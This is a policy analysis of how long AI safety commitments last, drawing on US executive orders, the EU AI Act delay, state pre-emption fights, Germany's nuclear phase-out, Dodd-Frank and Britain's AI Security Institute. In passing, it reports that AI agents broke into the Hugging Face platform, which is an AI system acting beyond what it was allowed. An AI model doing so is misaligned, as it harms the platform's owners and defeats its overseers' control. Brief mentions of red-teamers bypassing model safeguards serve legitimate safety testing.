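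FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written between the 2024 election and the inauguration, quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who pointed out that Trump had already vowed to repeal Biden's AI order. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy.

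The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* describes the cancellation of the duty to report safety tests as part of a wider move away from oversight. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required reports every three months, but it never issued a final version, so the new administration had no binding rule to repeal and did not need to go through notice and comment. Finishing the regulation that winter might not have saved it, since the new Congress could have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act.

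More of the rules for the government's own use of AI survived. The White House budget office issued them in a guidance memo in March 2024, and the new administration replaced that memo in April 2025. The replacement kept a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for the uses with the most serious consequences. The new officials could have dropped both, so these parts survived because the officials found them useful, not because the memo was hard to change.

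Agencies' inventories of their AI systems had better legal protection, because Congress had required them by statute in December 2022, before Biden's order. In November 2026, Jones Walker still listed the inventories among the records that congressional committees might want to examine.

Some of the order's technical content also survived outside the executive branch. The testing guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in 2024 were voluntary, so companies could keep using them whatever the president did. A Utah bill and a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A definition that others can copy may outlast the rule it came from, although a threshold based on computing power is prone to drift.

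Biden left office less than fifteen months after signing the order. His administration had time to issue guidance and guidelines, but not to finish the one regulation that would have bound developers.

### How the EU postponed its own law

The European Union put its AI safety rules in a statute, the AI Act of 2024, whose duties were to take effect in stages. Many of the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, and were due to begin on 2 August 2026. But companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, and the standards weren't ready.

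On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes them as the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* sets out the main date changes.

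| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Changing the Act required a proposal from the Commission, then approval by a majority of the European Parliament and by at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Even so, they approved the change within about eight months because enough of them agreed that the deadline was a problem. By contrast, Tech Brew reported that in February 2025 the EU backed away from rules on liability for AI harms. Those rules were still only a proposal, so the Commission could drop them without asking legislators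 to repeal anything.

The Commission had suggested that the high-risk duties should begin only after it had confirmed that the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, rejected this and chose fixed dates. This matters for durability because the Commission could have held up the duties on its own under its plan by delaying its decision. Moving a fixed date requires all three institutions to act again.

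They also kept a duty to register some systems, which the Commission had wanted to drop, and left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. They added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But they weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough. Instead, the Commission and member states are supposed to help companies improve that understanding.

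The postponement will permanently affect some systems. Cooley explains that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before its compliance date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The sixteen-month delay lets more systems qualify for this exemption. A company that sells hiring software in October 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the duties, while a competitor that enters the market three months later would have to comply.

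Supporters of the Act can reasonably argue that enforcing duties companies had no agreed way to meet would have been unfair. The Act will be tested in 2027, when legislators find out whether the standards are ready and decide whether to keep to the new date. The Reagan administration's treatment of the airbag rule shows that a postponement can lead to repeal, although many postponed rules eventually take effect.

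### The federal effort to override state AI laws

Congress can override a state law with a federal statute, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, even though Republicans controlled both houses. Supporters later failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, again because members of both parties resisted, according to Jones Walker.

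President Trump then turned to the powers he could use without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some of the money from a federal broadband programme. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on states not enforcing such laws.

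The order directed the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways to use existing federal statutes to override state laws. It also directed two of Trump's advisers to draft a new statute that would not override state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

The order couldn't void a state law by itself, as Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out within days of the signing. Nearly a year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the main federal attempts to override state laws had still not produced a statute.

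Even so, two state measures ended or failed after federal pressure. One was a Utah Republican's bill on frontier developers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had passed a House committee without opposition. The bill failed in the Senate.

In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued to stop it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado's Attorney General then agreed with both to ask for a pause, and a judge suspended enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, before any court had ruled on whether the original law was valid. According to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the new law drops the duties to run a risk management programme and assess each system every year, and focuses on notice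 and disclosure.

How much the federal government contributed to the result in Colorado is unclear. The governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order, so they might have replaced it anyway. But the lawsuit gave them another reason to do so before the law took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal singled out the Colorado law in July, but the state had already repealed it by then.

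In June 2026, members of both parties in the House published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and make rules for businesses that use AI, but the three restricted areas are central to many proposals for regulating frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reported that 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September not to override state AI laws at all.

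The elections of 3 November 2026 changed what Congress was likely to do. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and well short of the two thirds needed in each house to override a veto.

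On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the change by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Under the veto-player model, a stalemate seems likely. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides stricter state laws, while leading Democrats want a national minimum that leaves those laws in place. Unless one side gives up its position in exchange for something else, neither can pass its version, and state laws will stay in force. But the outgoing Congress was still in session after the election, and Jones Walker warned that language overriding state laws could reappear in a must-pass bill. The election had no direct effect on the December order, which remains in force until a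 president revokes it or a court blocks it.

### Whether fifty legislatures are safer than one

One party rarely controls every state. After the 2026 elections, Democrats held 30 governorships and Republicans most of the rest, so a safety rule that loses support in one state may keep it in another. States can also defend themselves in court. The Colorado Attorney General's office filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration between January 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Defending Colorado*. But Colorado also agreed to suspend its own AI law, so a state won't necessarily fight for every rule it has passed.

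A safety law is harder to undo when more states have passed it, but Congress can override them all at once. As a rough example, suppose ten states have the same law, and each has a 30% chance of repealing it within ten years. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would repeal it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if there is also a 20% chance that Congress overrides all ten laws, the chance that at least one survives is only about 80%. A federal statute with a 10% chance of repeal would be more likely to last. States add the most durability when Congress has passed no strong law of its own and is unlikely to pass a weak one that overrides theirs.

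Courts can also use an old federal statute to override a state law. *State AG News* (2026), a Crowell & Moring digest, reported in September that a federal court had struck down a New York law that would have made energy producers pay $75 billion over climate change. The court held that the law was incompatible with the federal Clean Air Act. The FTC's July 2026 proposal would apply a similar argument to AI, based on its existing power over deceptive business practices. If courts accept that argument, they could override some state AI laws even if Congress does nothing.

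The main objection to relying on states is that their laws may conflict. Trump warned of "50 different regulatory regimes" in his December order. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

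Counting laws doesn't show how often they contradict each other. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 10, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 10, though this takes extra work. Real contradictions are a more serious problem. In a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, the trade group's president, said that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting how they collect or keep the personal information they need to do it. He also warned that small businesses would struggle most with differing rules. This concern is stronger for laws that cover every employer with hiring software than for laws that cover only the handful of developers able to train a frontier model.

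Butler replied in the same debate that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle direct contradictions. A strong enough federal law would give states less reason to add their own rules. But companies would still face differing laws wherever a state went further, and courts would have to decide which state laws counted as "more protective".

A single national rule that states can't exceed would solve the industry's problem more completely. But developers would then have only one set of safety duties, which Congress could weaken in a single budget bill. Even a temporary override has a drawback when the technology changes quickly. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

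## Judging a commitment made after a crisis

When several actors must agree before a policy changes, a strict safety rule is hard to pass and hard to repeal. A crisis can bring them into agreement for a few months, though that agreement may end long before the risk does. Many safety commitments date from such periods, when ministers have strong reasons to promise something and opponents are reluctant to argue in public.

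### Why attention rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about American concern for the environment. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first the problem exists and may already alarm experts, but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, people learn how much a solution would cost and that some of them would have to give up benefits. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, get bored, or find the subject too threatening to think about. In the last stage the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though usually more than it got before the cycle began.

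Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, if its causes brought large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and if it didn't stay exciting. Risks from frontier AI meet the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because new models are so often in the news. Downs also observed that agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic stage often carry on after the public has lost interest.

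In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that start the cycle, which he called focusing events. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or point to greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Officials and industry therefore have no chance to prepare their account of what happened before the public hears about it.

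Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use it. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers who had worked on safer buildings for years urged Congress to focus on prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so Congress mostly discussed relief. A bill on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Its requirement for double hulls on tankers took full effect in 2015, long after public attention to the spill had faded.

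### How a policy builds its own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied several major American reforms and found that what happened after they became law decided whether they lasted. The 1986 tax reform closed many special tax breaks and cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28%, but Congress raised the rate again within a few years and kept adding new breaks. Each break had its own lobby, while the benefits of a simple tax code were spread so thinly that nobody organised to defend it.

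Airline deregulation lasted much better. The 1978 law set a date for abolishing the board that controlled fares and routes, and the board closed at the end of 1984. By then new airlines had entered the market and the old ones had rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Most large airlines had opposed the law, but returning to the old rules would have made much of the investment in these changes worthless, and the board that had enforced those rules was gone.

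This is an example of policy feedback, in which a policy, once in force, creates groups and habits that strengthen or weaken it. Suppose the minister's testing pledge costs a developer $10 million to prepare for and then $1 million a year to keep up with, while customers pay an extra $2 million a year for models that a public body has tested. The developer would lose $5 million over the first five years, so it lobbies against the pledge. But once it has spent the $10 million, repeal won't bring the money back. Keeping the tests would earn it $5 million over the next five years, so it now has a reason to defend them.

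Other groups adapt to the tests too. Insurers start asking for the test reports, hospitals require them in contracts, and consultants sell help with the preparation. Each group would lose something specific if the tests ended, and would know whom to complain to. A minister who wants to drop the pledge then faces opposition from groups that had no stake in it when his predecessor announced it.

Feedback can also work against a policy. If customers pay nothing extra for a tested model, the developer loses $1 million every year and keeps wanting repeal. Feedback isn't automatic either, and Freitas-Groff found no sign of it in the state referendums he studied.

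### Germany's nuclear phase-out

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned Germany's Social Democrats against nuclear power, but they didn't lead a government until 1998, when they formed a coalition with the Greens. The coalition negotiated a phase-out with the power companies and wrote it into a law that took effect in April 2002. The law banned new commercial reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. At normal output, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

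A limit on how much more electricity a reactor can produce is weaker than a closing date, because a company can produce less and wait for a friendlier government. Critics accused some operators of doing this before the 2009 election. Angela Merkel left the law alone from 2005 to 2009, while her conservatives governed with the Social Democrats. After the election she governed with the pro-business Free Democrats, and in autumn 2010 the new coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years but kept the ban on new ones. The coalition no longer had a majority in the upper house, so it argued that the change didn't need that house's consent.

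On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within three days Merkel had suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives, and the seven oldest reactors soon shut down. On 27 March her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. At the end of June the lower house voted 513 to 79 for a new phase-out. It closed eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

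Those dates survived three elections and most of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when gas was short and the Free Democrats wanted to keep the reactors open. Chancellor Olaf Scholz gave the last three reactors an extra three and a half months, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

The 2011 law held even after public opinion had turned against the closures, so public fear doesn't explain why it lasted. A poll for the broadcaster ARD at the time of the last closures found that 59% of Germans thought closing the reactors was a mistake. A reactor's licence to produce power expired on its closing date, so keeping it open required a new law before then. The operators had also planned for closure and argued against a long extension. They hadn't ordered new fuel, and their staff had made other plans.

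Feedback had also created supporters for renewable energy. Since 2000 a separate law had guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, and many households and farmers had bought solar panels or shares in wind farms. Renewables grew from about 6% of German electricity use in 2000 to about 46% in 2022. The Greens were back in government by then, and the coalition couldn't easily pass a long extension without them.

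The 2010 extension lasted a much shorter time, but it was still expensive. Some companies had invested because of it, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the state owed them compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion for this and for electricity allowances they could no longer use. None of this shows that the phase-out was wise, and many critics argue that Germany should have closed its coal plants first.

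### Dodd-Frank and its partial repeal

The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010. It put large banks under stricter supervision, including yearly tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices mortgages, credit cards and other loans.

Congress left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write about 390 rules. After five years they had finished just over 60% of them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The delay helped the banks, because regulators made many of the decisions with bank lobbyists still watching and few voters paying attention. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a limit on banks' derivatives trading by attaching the repeal to a spending bill it had to pass to keep the government open.

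In 2017, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, the House voted to remove much of the Act. The Senate never voted on that bill. It passed a narrower one by 67 votes to 31, and President Trump signed it in May 2018.

| Part of Dodd-Frank | Before the 2018 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stricter supervision | Banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Banks with at least $250 billion; regulators could include those above $100 billion |
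| Limits on banks trading with their own money | All banks | Most banks under $10 billion exempt |
| Mortgage lending rules | Few exemptions for small banks | More exemptions for small banks |
| Central clearing of many derivatives | Required | Unchanged |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | In place | Unchanged |

Republicans held 51 Senate seats and needed at least nine more votes to end debate. Small and regional banks could help win those votes because they operated in every state and could plausibly say they hadn't caused the crisis. Dodd-Frank's rules cost them money and gave them little in return. The largest banks had less public sympathy and had already paid for their compliance systems. Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in 2017 that the bank wasn't looking to throw out all of Dodd-Frank.

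Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, enough that the original law would have put it under stricter supervision automatically. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, but also found that the 2018 law, and the way it had applied that law, had weakened supervision. Nobody can be sure that the old rules would have saved the bank, because it failed after interest rates rose, and the official stress tests of those years mostly assumed that rates would fall.

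The consumer bureau had a different weakness. Its independent funding offered little protection once its own head wanted it to do less. Congress had arranged for the bureau to get its money from the Federal Reserve so that later Congresses couldn't cut it off in the yearly budget. The bureau kept its powers through 2018. But in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%, in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

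### The American order of June 2026

The June order was prompted by a warning rather than a disaster. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Fortune (2026) called the administration's sudden interest in oversight a "policy pirouette" because Trump's advisers had attacked similar ideas under Biden.

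Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly included a request for up to 90 days' access to new models. But Pompilio (2026) writes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The postponement itself may therefore have changed very little.

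Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let developers ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order barred officials from using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. It gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

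According to an unnamed source quoted by Axios, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after the signing, and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or face licensing restrictions (Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). The source also said that Anthropic had already completed testing with the government and received approval to release Fable.

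A formal US government directive, based on export controls, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The directive gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

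Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, said the order "was supposed to bring some order to the situation" and had clearly failed. He also called the government's plan to vet models "not voluntary at all". Politico reported his comments in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The liberal Brennan Center was similarly critical in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), so the criticism didn't come only from opponents of regulation.

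Export controls rest on a separate authority, so officials could reply that they broke nothing in the order. That doesn't fully answer Thierer, because a developer agrees to a voluntary review partly in the expectation that passing will settle the matter. If Axios' source is right, Anthropic passed and lost its product within a week of releasing it. That gave other developers less reason to give the government early access, even though the order's wording hadn't changed. The Next Web (2026) reported that by late June some AI executives were asking for formal regulation because they found improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

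The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It kept the text secret, but people briefed on it told Axios for a *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, that it covered only closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files. It didn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and it gave the reviews to various officials rather than a single office.

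Axios' later *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies at the August meeting couldn't copy the document, so they have had to work from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final version also had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

In December 2026 the June order is still in force, but the administration's attention has moved to the Accord that six companies signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards self-policing. On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates for some of their promises under the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord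 on Thursday* (2026). No public record shows which models the government has reviewed under the order, or what it found.

### Does attention or inertia decide?

Scholars disagree about how much of a crisis law survives. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the legal scholar John Coffee argued that financial regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as markets recover, because investors lose interest while banks stay engaged. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in which government powers grow during an emergency and afterwards shrink only part of the way back.

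Coffee still wanted Congress to act in a crisis, because he thought it couldn't overcome the banks' resistance at any other time. Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, argued instead that Congress legislates badly in a panic, and that financial laws passed in one should expire unless a later Congress renews them. Romano is right that inertia protects mistakes as well as good rules. But an expiry date also lets organised opponents end a law just by blocking the vote to renew it.

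The veto-player model shows how a rule can lose some of its strength and keep the rest. Suppose strictness is measured on a scale where 0 means no AI rule, which is the current situation. The president wants a rule at 2 and the House wants one at 3. A new rule also needs 60 senators, and the most reluctant of them wants 0, so nothing passes. Then an accident raises the level everyone wants by 6 for a few months, and they pass a statute at 6.

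When the alarm is over, everyone goes back to what they wanted before. The president and the House would now like a weaker statute, but they need 60 senators to pass that too. If the strictest senator they need wants a strictness of 5, they can weaken the statute only to just above 4. A few months of alarm have moved the rule from 0 to about 4, and it will stay there until an election changes who holds the vetoes.

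Dodd-Frank fits this quite well. Congress weakened it once the crisis had receded, but only as far as the pivotal senators would support. The weaker rules for regional banks support Coffee's argument, since those banks kept lobbying after the public had lost interest, while the parts that Congress left alone support Higgs's.

Germany's nuclear phase-out suggests that crisis measures don't always fade as attention does. The 2011 law should have been weakest in 2022, when Fukushima was a distant memory and high energy prices gave politicians a good reason to abandon it, but they delayed the phase-out by only 15 weeks. The 2002 law, which no recent accident had prompted, lost its timetable after eight years, when a coalition that disliked it took power. But closing dates, an existing anti-nuclear party and a growing renewable industry also helped the 2011 law last, so the case doesn't show that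 any law passed in a panic would have lasted as long.

Officials bypassed the American order's procedure ten days after Trump signed it. They were still alarmed at the time, and the attack on Hugging Face in July gave them further reason for concern, so falling attention can't explain the bypass. The order also had no inertia to protect it, because developers had built nothing around it and the framework didn't yet exist. An administration is still improvising in the middle of a crisis, and a new measure can undermine the one before it.

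How long a commitment lasts therefore depends more on what people must do to keep it going than on how worried they were when they made it. Inattention helped Germany's nuclear phase-out because reactors lost their licences by default, but a testing pledge would end if people stopped paying attention to it.

### Signs to look for in the first year

Four signs usually show within a year whether a commitment is likely to last, so a forecaster doesn't have to wait eight years to judge it.

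| Sign | German law of 2011 | Dodd-Frank | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | A closing date for every reactor | Deadlines for many rules, often missed | Deadlines of 30 and 60 days, with none for later reviews |
| Money | Closures needed no yearly budget | Independent funding for the consumer bureau | Existing budgets only |
| A responsible body | Nuclear regulators that already existed | Named regulators and a new bureau | Several agencies |
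| Beneficiaries who would notice repeal | Owners of renewable power; Green voters | Borrowers, though few of them organised | Perhaps the largest developers |

A date in a commitment is most useful when it falls after the next election and something happens automatically on that date unless somebody acts. The American deadlines were for designing the framework, so officials could meet them without ever reviewing a model.

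A commitment counts as funded if it has a line in next year's budget, since almost any agency can move a few staff around in the first months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that Trump's AI executive order relied on existing funds, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 money for the order's new clearinghouse, which is meant to coordinate repairs to software flaws. When Trump signed the order, the recruitment programme meant to supply cyber specialists had taken on ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

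An outsider can check whether a commitment has a responsible body by asking who would have to explain a missed test. Three departments share the job of designing the American framework, and others advise them. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were in dispute over the Treasury's role within weeks of the signing. By then, several of the White House's technology advisers had also left or were about to leave.

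Whether beneficiaries will defend the commitment is harder to judge, because they have to know that they benefit from it. The largest developers may come to value a review that smaller rivals can't easily enter. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework's text published. Until it is published, a hospital or a power company can't tell whether officials have tested the models that might be used against it, and wouldn't know to object if the testing stopped.

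The next evidence on the order should come early in 2027. The president's budget request will show whether the Treasury wants money for the clearinghouse. A new federal task force on AI is also due to report around 1 February and could recommend putting a single office in charge of the reviews.

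## Judging a pledge that depends on one leader

Some commitments last only as long as one politician cares about them. When a prime minister takes up AI safety, officials notice and do the work, but the next prime minister may never ask about it. Britain is a good place to study this because it made several AI pledges under three prime ministers and changes leaders often. Five prime ministers took office and left between July 2016 and July 2026, serving an average of two years each. Only one of them, Rishi Sunak, handed over to another party.

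At that rate, a British commitment has to survive about five changes of leader to last ten years. If each change has a 20% risk of ending it, the commitment has a 33% chance of surviving all five. If it depends so little on the leader that the risk is only 5% per change, that chance rises to 77%.

### Two promises under three prime ministers

Sunak, a Conservative, founded UK AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a meeting he held at Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley summit. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), set out plans to test for dangerous capabilities, effects on society, weak security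 and loss of human control.

Labour won the July 2024 election, and the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, kept the institute. In February 2025 his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave the institute £240 million that year and puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million.

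Labour had also promised a law in its 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). Nine companies had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Jackson (2025) explains in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that one main purpose of the law was to make them keep that agreement.

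The King's Speech of July 2024 set out the new government's plans for legislation. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on powerful AI models, but it named no AI bill. It did name a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025 and still intend to pass.

The government kept delaying the AI law. In November 2024 Kyle said he would bring it in within a year. In January 2025 the government promised to consult on it "shortly" and to give the institute a statutory basis, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). A month later, anonymous Labour sources said that ministers would wait until at least the summer to try to please the Trump administration. That summer ministers reportedly decided on a wider bill that would also cover copyright,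 which added a second set of disputes.

Ministers repeated the promise in June 2025, but by September they hadn't even published a consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out. Kyle then moved to another department. In December, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties called for tighter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, but still no bill appeared.

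The bill reportedly dropped out of the government's plans in Starmer's last months in office. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the department that had been drafting it. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on a government bill under Burnham either. No minister has formally withdrawn the manifesto pledge, so it lapsed, and it did so while Starmer, who made it, was still in office.

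### Why the institute lasted and the bill didn't

| | The institute | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 people, many of them technical experts | Officials in one department, with other work to do |
| Money | About £66 million a year | None of its own |
| Developers | Get their models tested and faults reported | Would have had new legal duties |
| Users in government | Prime ministers, other ministers and security agencies | None until it became law |
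| Parliamentary time | None needed | Months of debate in both houses |

The institute's staff gave each new government advice it could use. In August 2025 Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his AI adviser. She reported directly to him and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In April 2026 two ministers wrote to business leaders about the dangers of Anthropic's model Mythos. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* shows that they relied on the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. A minister who closed the institute would have to get such advice elsewhere, probably from the companies.

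Developers also benefit from the arrangement. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article, reports that a team at the institute got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix the problems and report back. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

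Nobody had a comparable stake in the bill. No one lost a job or a contract when it slipped by six months, and most voters were thinking about other things. City AM cited YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator, so lack of public support doesn't explain what happened. Ministers could also easily defend each delay by saying that the law was still coming.

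A less flattering explanation for the institute's survival is that it requires so little of anyone. Companies give it access voluntarily and can ignore its advice. A law would have imposed duties and penalties, and so would have drawn opposition, including from an American administration that objected to European regulation. Both explanations fit the facts, and two British cases aren't enough to distinguish them. The comparison also doesn't show that institutes last longer than laws, because this law was never passed. If Parliament had passed it in 2025, Burnham would have needed another act to repeal it.

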